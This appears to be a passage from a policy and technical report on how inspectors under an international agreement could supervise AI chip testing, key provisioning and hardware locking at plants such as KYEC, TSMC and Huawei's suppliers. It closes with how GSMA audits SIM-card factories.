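NVIDIA sends chips to King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a Taiwanese company that tests chips but does not package them. According to TVBS's *AI Chip Testing Demand Transforms KYEC* (2026), KYEC offers wafer probing, final test, burn-in and system-level test, and its main sites for advanced work are Zhunan, Toufen and Tongluo in Miaoli County. Taipei Times (2025) reports that KYEC does final test and burn-in for NVIDIA and TSMC. A KYEC press release (2026) lists all four kinds of test at the plant it opened in Singapore in May, which handles chips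 for AI, cars and consumer electronics.

TSMC does advanced packaging as well as wafer fabrication. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* counts 11 advanced packaging facilities across six places in Taiwan. An inspectorate would need TSMC's help to find out which of them handle AI chips in a given month.

According to AMD's annual report for 2025, the foundry either sorts AMD's wafers or delivers them to partners in the Asia-Pacific region that package and test the finished chips. The partners are KYEC, Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL) and two joint ventures with Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese company. This list covers all of AMD's products, so some of these firms may not handle AI accelerators.

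| Firm | Work | Sites | Minimum count |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Advanced packaging | Hsinchu, Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung, Chiayi, Tainan | 11 |
| KYEC, Taiwan | Wafer test, final test, burn-in, system-level test | Zhunan, Toufen, Tongluo | 3 |
| KYEC, Singapore | The same four tests | Ang Mo Kio | 1 |
| SPIL | Packaging and test for AMD | At least one | 1 |
| Tongfu joint ventures | Packaging and test for AMD | At least one each | 2 |

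That makes 18 facilities. The true number is probably higher, because the table leaves out the TSMC fabs that sort wafers and the contract manufacturers that put NVIDIA's chips onto boards.

Three American sites should join the list. Amkor is building a $2 billion packaging and test plant in Peoria, Arizona, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*. NVIDIA will prepay for part of Amkor's US expansion, and the two companies will develop packaging and testing methods together, according to Reuters' *Nvidia, Amkor strike $1.5 billion chip packaging deal* (2026). In July, KYEC approved a US plant costing up to $1.4 billion, DIGITIMES reports. TSMC plans to open an advanced packaging site in Arizona by 2029, according to Brown's *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (2026).

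Governments can also bring the chips to the inspectors. In February 2026 the US government licensed NVIDIA to ship small quantities of H200 chips to particular customers in China, on condition that the chips are first inspected in the United States. One checkpoint is much cheaper than 18, but it only works on chips that the owner sends there, so it would miss a die that somebody had already taken out of the plant.

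### Plants that test Chinese accelerators

Huawei's Ascend is the main Chinese AI chip. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for NVIDIA. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the newer Ascend dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that SMIC is adding advanced capacity in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing, so wafer test could happen in any of these cities or at a contractor.

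The packagers are harder to identify. Liao's *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* links four firms with domestic AI processors: JCET, Tongfu, Huatian and SJ Semiconductor. These firms are candidates, but the list does not establish that any of them packages Ascend. SJ Semiconductor looks especially relevant because it already mass-produces packages that combine several dies, according to TrendForce's *SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Wins IPO Nod as China Bets on Advanced Packaging* (2026). The article also reports that a single unnamed customer provides over 70% of the company's revenue.

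The ownership of SJ Semiconductor shows why the inspector can't rely on the foundry and the test firm to check each other. SMIC and JCET founded the company together in Jiangyin in 2014, and China's state chip investment fund backs it. OpenTitan assumes that the foundry will not collude with the test firm, which would be hard to justify here.

One site for each of the four packagers and one for each of SMIC's three cities makes seven to start with, but the number could rise quickly. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counts nearly ten major new packaging projects between May and July alone, though some are for cars or memory. TrendForce's *China’s OSATs Step Up* (2026) reports that Tongfu announced plans in January to raise 4.4 billion yuan for advanced packaging. A planner might therefore budget for seven to 17 sites. Keeping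 one post occupied around the clock takes about five people once leave is included, so two inspectors on duty at each site would require a staff of 70 to 170, which a treaty organisation could manage. It would be harder to know that the list of sites is complete, because the host could test chips in an undeclared building.

### What is public about NVIDIA's and Huawei's identities

Before choosing a stage, an inspector needs to know when the existing chips get their keys. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues intercepted the exchanges between NVIDIA's H100 and NVIDIA's software to work out much of how the chip proves its identity. Each H100 has a unique device identity key that only one security processor on the chip can read. The key is burned into fuses "during silicon manufacturing", which could mean wafer test or final test, at TSMC, KYEC or somewhere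 else.

The H100 proves its identity with a chain of five certificates:

1. The root certificate, which NVIDIA signs with the root key itself.
2. The model certificate.
3. The provisioner certificate, for the authority that certifies individual chips.
4. The device identity certificate, for the key in this particular GPU.
5. The attestation certificate, which the device identity key signs. It covers the key that signs the chip's reports.

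The GPU supplies the last two certificates in the chain, and NVIDIA's driver supplies the rest. The chip computes the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. A careful verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether any of the certificates have been revoked. Under an agreement with a rival state, inspectors would need their own record of revocations, because otherwise the chip's designer could keep a certificate in use by having its server report it as valid.

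The provisioner certificate is the most relevant to supervision. If NVIDIA has a separate provisioner authority for each plant, an inspector can compare each plant's output with the certificates its authority signed. It is unclear from Gu and colleagues' account whether NVIDIA does this. NVIDIA does have separate authorities for a different component, the Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) in the switch trays that connect the GPUs in a rack. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes a root authority that certifies a TPM authority at headquarters, which certifies separate provisioning authorities for the manufacturing facilities. The facility's authority then certifies each module's attestation key.

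This arrangement would suit AI chips well, because inspectors who caught one plant cheating could stop trusting its certificates without affecting chips from other plants. However, a certificate shows which key signed it, not where the chip was at the time. If a plant lent its HSM to an undeclared site, chips provisioned there would still get certificates naming the declared plant.

The modules also arrive with a second key that their manufacturer has certified. NVIDIA can check this key before it adds its own identity, but doing so means trusting another factory. Some NVIDIA GPU boards also depend on another company's part. Gu and colleagues describe an optional external root of trust, a Microchip controller that checks the GPU's early firmware. An inspector has to check that a certificate belongs to the GPU and not to a separate controller on the same board.

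Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's work on Ascend gives die sizes, memory and production volumes, which help with counting chips, but it does not establish whether each chip has its own key, whether equipment injects that key, or who signs the certificate and where. What is known about NVIDIA's chain may not apply to Huawei's. An inspectorate should ask Huawei for written answers and test them on chips its inspectors choose before deciding where to station staff.

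### Wafer test, final test or board test

A small example shows what the inspector gains and loses by starting later. The yields in it are invented, and real ones vary a great deal between products. A plant starts with 100 wafers of 60 dies each, or 6,000 dies. Of these, 70% pass wafer test, and the plant puts the 4,200 good dies into 2,100 two-die packages. Final test passes 95% of the packages, or 1,995. Board test passes 98% of those, so about 1,955 reach customers. The table assumes that each die gets its own key once it has passed the test in question.

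| | Wafer test | Final test | Board or system test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies already rejected before the inspector arrives | 0 | 1,800 | 2,010 |
| Keys wasted on dies that fail later | 290 | 80 | 0 |
| Journeys left before the customer | To packaging, to final test, to board assembly | To board assembly | To the customer |
| Electrical access | Probes on the bare die's pads | The package's contacts | The board's connectors |

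Supervising at an earlier stage means that fewer dies are rejected before the inspector arrives, but it wastes more keys. Wasted keys are the smaller problem, because a key costs almost nothing to make and the registry can revoke its certificate once somebody has accounted for the dead chip. A die that the plant rejected before the inspector arrived may still work. If the plant had falsely marked 2% of its 4,200 good dies as failures, it would have 84 working dies, enough for 42 packages that an inspector at final test would not see.

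Wafer test is a strong candidate for the first stage to supervise, because every die is still at a known position on a wafer and the inspector can tell how many dies there should be.

The main weakness of provisioning keys at wafer test is that the dies must then travel. KYEC does not package chips, so a die that it probes has to go to a packager and come back for final test. Even at the Singapore plant, where one team of inspectors could watch all four kinds of test, the dies have to leave between tests. A truckload of good dies that already hold keys is a more attractive target than a truckload of locked ones. A plant can reduce this risk by recording and locking the dies at wafer test but holding back the final key and certificate until after packaging, much as OpenTitan does.

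Supervision that begins at wafer test also misses any die that passed it before the agreement came into force. Such a stockpile can be large. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and relied on this "die bank" through 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's model projects that Huawei will use up its foreign stockpile during 2026, but a government that expects supervision to start in a year could order its foundry to build a new one. Supervision at final test would cover those dies as long as the host packaged them at a declared site. Chips the host had already finished would need a separate registration campaign.

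Access to the chip's circuits also narrows between wafer and server. On a bare die, probes can touch pads that the package later covers, so a tester can read fuses and test circuits directly. After packaging, a tester has only the contacts that the designer chose to bring out. Once the chip is in a server, an inspector usually depends on the board's firmware to relay messages. The loss of access also limits what the plant's technicians can do to a chip once its debug circuits are out of reach. To confirm that raw fuse access has closed, an inspector should therefore try to use it at final test, when it is supposed to be blocked.

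Provisioning would take little time on test equipment. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 contain about 3 million compute dies, so an extra second per die would take about 830 hours over the year, roughly a tenth of one tester's time. Even a ten-second procedure would occupy the equivalent of one additional tester. Plants may still object, because the equipment is expensive and already in demand. TVBS reports that AI chips now need as much as eight kilowatts, up from about three, and that longer tests have made testing capacity a bottleneck. Delays from inspection itself, such as holding a lot until two people agree on a count, would probably cost plants more than the added test time.

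Board test is the worst stage at which to begin supervision, because a packaged chip is already small, valuable and easy to carry. There are also many more sites to supervise, since every server maker has its own assembly lines. The advantage of this stage is that the chip is close to its final installation, so the inspector can request an attestation from it and check that it matches the registry. Random checks would be enough for this.

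If an agreement's budget covers permanent inspectors at two stages, the stages should be wafer test and final test. If it covers only one, the choice depends on how well a blank chip stays locked. Inspectors need to be at wafer test if the lock is weak, because missing dies are easiest to notice there. If the lock is strong, final test is the better choice because the chip gets its unlocking key there.

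### One key at the wafer and one after packaging

Alternatively, the chip's identity can depend on both stages. The patent application *Multi-stage provisioning of secret data* (2022) describes how to do this for an ordinary security chip. The method is meant to guard against a disloyal employee who steals keys from a provisioning appliance and uses them to certify a fake device.

The method starts with a hardware key that is the same in every chip. At wafer test, an appliance creates a separate "circuit probe" key for each die, encrypts it with the hardware key and sends it through the probes, together with a certificate. The die decrypts and stores the key. It does not reply, and it will not use the key until someone loads signed program code.

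After sawing and packaging, a different appliance loads the code and sends a "final test" key in the same way. The chip now generates a key pair of its own. It signs the new public key with both of the keys it has received and returns a report:

report = (*P*, *cert*₁, *cert*₂, *Sig*₁(*P*), *Sig*₂(*P*))

Here *P* is the chip's new public key, *cert*₁ and *cert*₂ are the certificates from wafer test and final test, and *Sig*₁ and *Sig*₂ are signatures made with the two keys. The appliance releases the chip only if every check passes. A repository stores the pairs of certificates and raises an alert if one appears twice.

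A valid report proves that whoever made it had both keys. If each site has kept its keys secret, only a chip that went through both sites can have both. A thief at KYEC's probe floor could not create a working identity without an accomplice at final test. The inspector can also calculate how many dead dies the plant should have. In the example above, the wafer-test appliance would issue 4,200 certificates and 3,990 of them would be paired with certificates from final test, so the plant should be able to show the inspector 210 dead dies.

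The proof is much weaker when one government controls both sites. Equipment injects both keys, so the two sites could together load them onto a laptop, which could then generate *P* and produce a perfect report. They might not need to break into the appliances, because both packages are encrypted with the same hardware key. Anyone who learned that key and recorded the traffic at both sites could recover every pair. The designer knows the hardware key and the foundry may too, as with Caliptra's class key.

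A shared hardware key also makes copying easier. A technician could record one encrypted package at wafer test and send it to two dies, then do the same at final test. Both dies would have the same two keys. The repository would detect the duplicate if both dies sent reports, but a cheater would send a report from only one, and the other could still sign as its twin. The inventors suggest that later checks can use just one of the two keys, which would make the twin harder to detect. Verifiers should use the key that the chip generated itself.

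These problems suggest that, in a supervised plant, the inspectors should own the appliance at one stage and the host should own the appliance at the other. The host would then need the inspectors' key to certify a laptop, and the inspectors could not impersonate the host's chips, which the host could reasonably fear. This would require the appliance to encrypt each package to a temporary public key from the die, as in OpenTitan's injection method, so that neither a recording nor the hardware key would help someone cheat.

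An advantage claimed in the application is that the wafer stage needs no reply from the chip, so it can run on existing test equipment with little or no delay. This change requires a two-way exchange, which takes longer and needs a working processor on the die. But a few seconds per die is not a large burden, as the previous calculation showed, and the inspector could also confirm that the key had reached the die. The certificate should record the die's position on the wafer so that the inspector knows which die has the key.

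### Packages with several compute dies

Most leading AI chips now have more than one compute die. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) forecasts that the two-die Blackwell will make up 71% of NVIDIA's high-end GPU shipments this year. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer 950 has two of about 400. TrendForce also reports that a Huawei patent points to a four-die package.

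The H100 has a single compute die, so Gu and colleagues' findings do not establish which Blackwell die holds the identity key, or whether both do. The three main options are to put one key for the whole package on one compute die, give each compute die its own key, or put the key on a separate die that handles input and output. The third option will become more attractive because NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, moves input and output onto separate dies. An image said to show the Ascend 950PR also appears to show separate dies for input and output.

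Putting the identity on one die is the cheapest option, but if Huawei did this with all 1.5 million of its chips for 2026, another 1.5 million compute dies would be left out of the registry. The Ascend evidence suggests that an inspector should not assume the second die needs the first to work. SemiAnalysis reports that the TSMC dies fit both the 910B and the 910C, and calculates that 2.9 million of them could fill 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C, which implies one die per 910B and two per 910C. The second die in a 910C is therefore the same kind that serves as the only compute die in a 910B.

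Putting the identity on the input/output (I/O) die has the same drawback. A plant could also build an unregistered package by pairing uncertified compute dies with an I/O die from a failed unit. The inspector would have to watch two kinds of die instead of one.

The safest rule is to give every compute die its own key at wafer test and link the keys after packaging. Suppose the dies have public keys *A* and *B*. At final test, each die signs the other's public key, and the registry stores

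package record = (*A*, *B*, *Sig*_A(*B*), *Sig*_B(*A*)).

The registry then has two die certificates and one package record for each chip, so the inspector can count both dies and packages. The signatures alone do not prove that the dies are in the same package, because a dishonest tester could relay messages to a die elsewhere. The inspector must therefore watch the exchange on an isolated tester with one package in the socket. A later attestation should require an answer from both dies.

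Linking the keys also helps with salvaged components. Makers often try to salvage a component that is only partly defective, and the portion they keep may not carry the identity.

| What is left over | What could go wrong | What the rules should require |
|---|---|---|
| A good die that nobody has packaged | It goes into an unregistered single-die chip | The die keeps its own certificate and stays in a sealed store until use or destruction |
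| A package with one dead die and the identity on the good one | The registry overstates the chip's computing power | The registry records it as a single-die chip |
| A package with one dead die and the identity on the dead one | The surviving die works without an identity | The plant certifies the survivor under supervision or destroys the package |
| A failed package with two certified dies | Two certificates remain valid for dead silicon | The registry revokes both certificates and the inspector sees the package destroyed |

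A surviving die without an identity is the most dangerous case, because a plant can truthfully describe it as part of a failed chip. Giving each die its own key at wafer test prevents this case.

Dies stacked on top of each other will need different rules. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's Feynman chips to stack layers of logic in 2028 and Huawei's Ascend to follow in 2030. Once the layers are bonded, a probe can't reach the pads between them, so any check on an individual layer has to happen before bonding. But a bonded layer is very hard to remove and use by itself, so one identity for the whole stack may be enough, as long as the inspector knows how many layers went into it and what happened to the unused ones.

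## Making chips unusable until they are provisioned

Hiding a leftover die is worthwhile only if the die works. Suppose a plant has written off 84 good dies as failures, as in the earlier example. If a certified chip differs from an uncertified one only in having a certificate, those 84 dies can train AI models as well as any others. A registry can't verify their identity, but an owner who is hiding them doesn't need it to. If every die starts locked, the 84 dies are useless until somebody unlocks them, and an inspector may be able to control who can do that.

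*ICtoken* (2024), a proposal for recording each chip's history in a digital token, uses a registry to stop a foundry from enrolling extra chips under the designer's name and selling them under the designer's brand. The foundry could still enrol them under another brand, so the scheme also supports a lock that stops the chips from working. A registry alone wouldn't stop a government that wants chips for its own data centres, because it doesn't need a brand.

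### Hardware metering

Researchers first designed such locks to protect chip designers from their foundries. *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (Alkabani and Koushanfar, 2007) gives an example in which Alice owns a design and pays Bob's foundry for a certain number of chips. Once Bob has the masks that print the circuit, he can make extra chips at little additional cost and sell them himself. Methods that let Alice track or control the chips Bob makes are called hardware metering.

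Passive metering gives each chip an identifier but doesn't stop it from working. Koushanfar, in *Hardware Metering*, points out that a foundry can easily copy a serial number from a package or a memory cell to another chip. An identifier based on manufacturing variation, as in a PUF, is much harder to copy. Either kind lets an inspector look for duplicates by sampling. In Koushanfar's analysis, there are *n* identities with *k* chips each, or *N* = *kn* chips in all. Once an inspector has tested *i* chips and found no match, *i*(*k* − 1) of the remaining chips would match one of them. The chance that the next chip is not a duplicate is therefore

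1 − *i*(*k* − 1)/(*N* − *i*).

Multiplying these chances for every chip after the first gives the chance of finding no duplicate, which falls quickly as more chips are tested. If a plant made two chips for each of a million identities, an inspector who tested about 3,500 of the two million chips would have a 95% chance of finding a matching pair. If the plant copied only 10,000 of the million identities, the inspector would need to test about 17,500 chips for the same chance. Both figures assume that the sample comes from all the chips, including hidden ones, so sampling is unlikely to catch a plant that sends every duplicate to an undeclared site.

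Active metering adds a lock. The first such scheme, by Alkabani and Koushanfar, uses the control circuit that moves a chip through a fixed set of states. The designer adds many extra states in which the chip does nothing useful. When the chip powers on, manufacturing variation determines its starting state, which is nearly always one of these. Only a particular sequence of inputs leads from there to normal operation, and finding it requires a map of all the states.

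In a small example, the original design has five states and the designer adds 27, for a total of 32. If every state were equally likely, about one chip in six would start in a working state. A control circuit with 40 bits of memory has about a trillion states, so with the same five working states the chance would be about one in 220 billion.

To unlock a chip, Bob reads its starting state and sends it to Alice, who uses her map to work out the sequence for that chip. The scheme depends on Bob not having the map. Alice can also add "black hole" states, which defeat attempts to guess the sequence and let her disable a chip later.

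### EPIC, key by key

EPIC (Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits), which Roy and colleagues published in 2008, uses public-key cryptography to control the unlocking. Koushanfar's survey describes four kinds of key:

| Key | Who makes it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Master key pair | The rights holder, once for the whole design | The private key signs unlocking messages and never leaves the rights holder; every chip contains the public key |
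| Chip key pair | Each chip, at random, when it first starts | The public key lets the rights holder encrypt a message that only this chip can read |
| Common key | The designer, at random, once for the whole design | It makes the locked circuit behave correctly |
| Input key | The rights holder, separately for each chip | It delivers the common key in a form that only one chip will accept |

The common key controls extra gates that the designer inserts on selected wires. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. An XNOR gate does the opposite. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) illustrates this with a tiny circuit with one gate of each type. The correct key is 0 for the XOR gate and 1 for the XNOR gate, and any other combination inverts at least one signal.

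The foundry starts a chip, reads its public key and sends it to the rights holder over a secure link. The rights holder then computes

input key = Sign(master private key; Encrypt(chip public key; common key)).

The chip checks the signature with the master public key, decrypts the message with its own private key and applies the common key to the gates.

The rights holder must encrypt the common key for a particular chip before signing it, so that the signature covers a message for that chip only. If the rights holder signed first, the signed common key would be the same for every chip. A foundry could then submit a public key from a laptop, decrypt the reply and encrypt the signed key again for as many chips as it liked. When encryption comes first, the foundry could still learn the common key with its laptop, but it couldn't produce a valid input key for another chip. The 2008 paper was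 ambiguous about the order, and a later version clarified it.

EPIC comes close to what an inspector needs, because whoever holds the master private key decides which chips will work. Each request also contains a public key that could go into a registry. But two chips with the same key pair would accept the same input key, so the inspector still has to check the random number generator.

### Why a plant would report a low yield

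A locked EPIC chip fails its electrical tests, so the plant has to unlock it before testing. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, identify unlocking before testing as the central flaw in most earlier metering schemes. A plant can falsely report that many chips failed and ask for more keys.

In the earlier example, a plant made 6,000 dies and 4,200 of them worked. Nobody knows before the test which ones work, so the rights holder has to send 6,000 input keys. The plant could then report a yield of 65% instead of 70%, hand over 3,900 good dies and keep 300 that are already unlocked but recorded as scrap. The inspector would have to compare the reported yield with the physical scrap, which the lock was supposed to make unnecessary.

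One remedy is to test chips while they are still locked. In *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking*, Plaza and Markov (2014) choose the locking gates so that a locked chip produces the same outputs as an unlocked one under the factory's test patterns, but not in normal use. The plant can then find the good dies without keys, and somebody else can unlock them at another site. For an inspector, this means the keys go only to dies that have already passed.

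### Secure Split-Test

Secure Split-Test goes further by preventing the plant from reading the test results. In the original version, from 2013, the plant had to send the rights holder a random number from each die and wait for a test key before it could continue. It did this once at the foundry and again at the assembly plant. Rahman and colleagues' Connecticut version (CSST) removes the wait by sending the data in batches:

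1. Each die generates a random number and stores it in write-once memory. The number locks the circuit and scrambles the test outputs. The die also encrypts the number with the rights holder's public key.
2. The foundry runs the tests. It sends the rights holder each die's identifier, which includes its position on the wafer, together with the encrypted number and a digest of the scrambled results.
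3. The rights holder decrypts the number, calculates the digest that a good die would produce and compares it with the one from the foundry.
4. The rights holder tells the foundry which dies passed. The foundry marks them and sends the wafers to the assembly plant for cutting and packaging.
5. The rights holder sends the assembly plant a new random number that changes the scrambling, so the plant can't reuse the foundry's results instead of running the tests.
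6. The assembly plant tests the packaged chips and sends back all the new digests together.
7. The rights holder checks the digests and returns a different final key for each chip that passed.
8. The assembly plant writes each key into a second write-once memory on the chip, which unlocks it.

A false report of low yield no longer helps the plant, because any good die whose test the plant spoils never gets a final key.

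The final key, FKEY, comes from a short calculation. The die's random number has three parts. TS scrambles the test outputs, while TF1 and TF2 lock the circuit. If *M* is the content of the second write-once memory, each locking gate produces

output = signal XOR TF1 XOR TF2 XOR *M*.

The signal passes through unchanged when the other three terms cancel out, which happens when *M* equals TF1 XOR TF2. The rights holder therefore sends

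FKEY = TF1 XOR TF2.

A chip with four locking gates might have TF1 = 1011 and TF2 = 0110, so that FKEY = 1101. Before unlocking, *M* is 0000, and TF1, TF2 and *M* combine to 1101, so three of the four gates invert their signals. Once *M* is 1101, the terms combine to 0000 and every signal passes unchanged. A second chip with TF1 = 0010 and TF2 = 1010 needs the key 1000. The first chip's key would leave two of the second chip's gates inverting.

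Four bits are far too few for a real lock, since one chip in 16 would have TF1 equal to TF2 and start unlocked. Rahman and colleagues use 1,024 bits in their size estimates. They calculate that the added circuits would take up at most about 1.6% of the area of a design with ten million gates. They also simulated 40 chips for each of two standard test circuits and found that, with suitable settings, about half of the bits in the scrambled results differed from the true ones, which makes the results about as hard to guess as random bits.

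One weakness of the formula for supervision is that anyone who learns the random number can calculate FKEY without the rights holder, who needs its private key only to read that number. A designer could make this possible by using a predictable random number generator. EPIC is better in this respect because the chip requires a signature.

CSST also can't cover tests that need a working chip. *An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) notes that a plant has to unlock chips before sorting them by speed. This is a bigger problem for AI chips, which also go through system-level tests. In the earlier example, about 40 packages failed at board test. With CSST, the plant would already have unlocked them, and it could add ten good packages to the failed ones.

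Zhang and colleagues propose a temporary key for these later tests. Part of the chip is designed to age quickly. After a certain amount of use, that part's output changes and the temporary key stops working, so the chip needs a permanent key from its designer. They report that the added circuits increase area by about 1.4% and power by about 1.3%. A temporary key is a good idea for supervision, although it may be hard to set precisely when the key expires because that depends on how transistors age.

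### Who holds the key when the designer is a suspect

In all these schemes, the rights holder is the designer, who wants to stop the plant from cheating. But in a rival state, the designer may be helping the plant cheat. If Huawei held the master key for the Ascend chips that SMIC makes, the lock would protect Huawei from SMIC but wouldn't help a foreign inspector.

The inspectorate therefore has to hold a key that the chip can't work without. The schemes differ in what else it needs. It would need the complete map of the control circuit to unlock Alkabani and Koushanfar's chips, and the correct answers to the factory's tests to judge CSST results. A host would be reluctant to give foreigners either one. EPIC requires much less, because the inspectorate could issue input keys with only the master private key and the common key.

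The inspectorate doesn't need to judge the tests, because its aim is to ensure that no chip works without being in the registry. A commercial rights holder does need to know whether a chip works, because it is paying for it. The host's designer can therefore decide which chips pass, and the inspectorate can release a key for each one after recording its identity. If the designer and the plant falsely declare a good chip dead, it stays locked. This only works if the plant can test chips while they are locked or with temporary keys.

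A neutral body could also hold the key. Koushanfar describes a similar arrangement for chips that contain circuit blocks from several companies, where a trusted certificate authority collects each company's unlocking keys. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that an international body, each key member state, or both could oversee the production of secure AI hardware, and the same choice exists for unlocking keys. The host would probably prefer a neutral body to its rival, because whoever holds the key could stop the host's chip production by refusing to use it.

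Even if the inspectorate holds the private key, a foundry that controls its own masks could bypass the lock by replacing the inspectorate's public key with another one or by making some wafers without the locking gates. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends auditing the final design and then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips.

### The record of logic locking

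Logic locking changes a circuit so that it works only with the right key, and its record is poor. Koushanfar's survey reported no successful logic-level attack on the EPIC locking scheme when the rights holder computes the input key properly. Plaza and Markov later recovered the common key in most of their trials by using the factory's test patterns and the correct responses to them. EPIC chips don't accept the common key directly, so an attacker would also have to make a small change to the masks, which is a serious obstacle for a thief but not for a government with its own foundry.

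Later schemes have had similar trouble. Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, conclude that attacks have repeatedly exposed significant weaknesses across the field. They blame adding locking gates to a finished design, and propose encrypting the description of the circuit itself. Their security tests assume an attacker who has the design files but no working chip, whereas a supervised plant would have thousands of working chips.

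Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026), in *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, argue that many schemes failed because they didn't rely on provably secure algorithms. But they also break an earlier scheme that did use a standard cipher, because an attacker could separate the cipher from the circuit it protected. Their own design combines a small cipher with two other techniques, and it withstood the attacks they tried. Because so many earlier schemes have failed, an inspectorate should wait for other researchers to attack this one before relying on it.

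Logic locking tries to hide the original design from the foundry, but when the plant is in a rival state, the host government can get that design from its own designer. It could then make unlocked chips without breaking any lock. An inspectorate should therefore choose a lock that remains secure when the host knows exactly how it works, such as a signature check, and focus on confirming that the finished chips contain it.

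### Fuse states, signed firmware and operating licences

Commercial chips already have simpler locks. They differ in what a plant gains by falsely reporting a good die as dead:

| Lock | What opens it | What the plant gets from a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse state with a shared token | A token that works on every die | A working die |
| Signed firmware | A program that runs on every die | A working die |
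| One-time key from the inspectorate | A signed message for one chip | A working die if the key came before the test, a locked one if it came after |
| Renewable licence from the inspectorate | A signed message for one chip and a limited amount of work | A die that stops when its test licence runs out |

The simplest way to lock a chip is with a fuse state, but in OpenTitan the same token unlocks every die, and the plant needs that token to do its job. The lock also covers only the security core unless the designer connects the AI circuits to it. Under supervised provisioning, turning on the AI circuits should require the inspectorate's signature for that particular die.

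Signed firmware has a similar problem. A chip that runs only signed firmware is useless without it, but the same file normally works on every chip of that model, so the plant could load it onto any number of hidden dies. The firmware can prevent this by checking for a licence specific to that chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how this could work on existing hardware.

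Each licence contains a chip's identifier, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and a regulator's signature. The chip checks that:

- the identifier is its own;
- the licence number is higher than any it has used before;
- the allowance is reasonable;
- the signature matches the regulator's public key.

The chip then records the licence number and starts counting down the clock cycles the licence allows. At zero, it stops until it gets another licence. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about six days at two gigahertz. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can deliver the licence on a physical drive.

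Time-limited licences could answer the false-yield objection without special ageing circuits. The inspectorate could license each chip for, say, four hours of testing, or about 3 × 10¹³ cycles. A plant could still report a good chip as dead and hide it, but the chip would stop working after four hours of use. To restart it, the plant would have to request a licence for a chip it had declared dead.

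The firmware version has a weakness in a rival state because the chip's manufacturer signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. A dishonest manufacturer could sign a version that contains a different key or doesn't check licences. Baker and colleagues raise the same concern about untrusted designers and conclude that the agreement would need a secure way to revoke signing keys. Scher and Thiergart consider firmware licences on current chips very unlikely to be secure against state actors, although they think security cameras and other tamper-evident measures might help.

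Petrie's 2025 design builds thousands of small licence-checking blocks into the silicon. Every block starts with an allowance of zero at power-on, so a new die is locked without anyone setting a fuse. The public key is also part of the circuit, so nobody at the test house can replace it. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari judges that off-switches of this kind still need research and development.

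The blocks don't identify the chip, so the design also needs a device identity key. The chip could then sign the blocks' random numbers, and the inspectorate could look up the chip in the registry. But a plant might get a registered chip to sign a hidden die's random numbers, so the signing circuit should accept numbers only from blocks on the same die. The inspectorate should also watch for chips that use too many licences. A chip that requests licences for 48 hours of work every day is probably sharing its identity with another chip.

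A chip that has never been provisioned should do no AI work at all, since it has no customer to inconvenience. For chips whose licence has expired, O'Gara and colleagues describe either a shutdown or continued operation at reduced capacity. Ansari cites a RAND proposal for a fallback to 1% of normal performance. That would make a single stolen chip nearly worthless, but all 1.5 million of Huawei's chips for 2026, running at 1%, would have roughly the raw computing power of 15,000 licensed ones.

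Renewable licences give the inspectorate more power than a one-time key, because it could shut down a country's data centres by refusing to renew their licences. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling. Sharing the authority to sign could reduce the danger, depending on whose signatures are required. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions a rule under which a licence from any one of a set of governments would be enough. If the host were in that set, it could license its own hidden chips. If every government had to sign, any one of them could shut the chips down by refusing.

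A better rule might require signatures from any two of the host, the rival and a neutral state. This would prevent the host from licensing a hidden chip alone, or the rival from blocking a legitimate one alone. No prototype of such shared control exists, according to Ansari, and its designers would still have to decide what happens when a government doesn't respond. Longer licences would give the parties more time to resolve a dispute, but would also let a hidden chip that had obtained one run for longer.

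## How other industries audit key provisioning, and what their audits missed

Outside auditors already visit factories to check how they put keys into chips, and some of those factories are in China. The closest example is the SIM card. Some plants load SIM keys while the chips are still on the wafer, normally as part of wafer test, according to *SAS for UICC Production (SAS-UP) Scope Definitions* (2023) from GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators. UICC is the technical name for the chip in a SIM card.

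### How GSMA audits a SIM plant

A SIM contains a secret key that the operator also holds. Anyone with a copy can impersonate the subscriber and may be able to decrypt calls, so operators want proof that SIM makers protect the keys. GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2023) describes the audits. Two auditors from different companies visit each plant together. GSMA chooses the companies by competitive tender, with help from operators that don't sell anything the scheme covers. The plant pays GSMA in advance, and GSMA pays the auditors. An auditor who fails a plant therefore doesn't lose a client, which is a good feature to copy.

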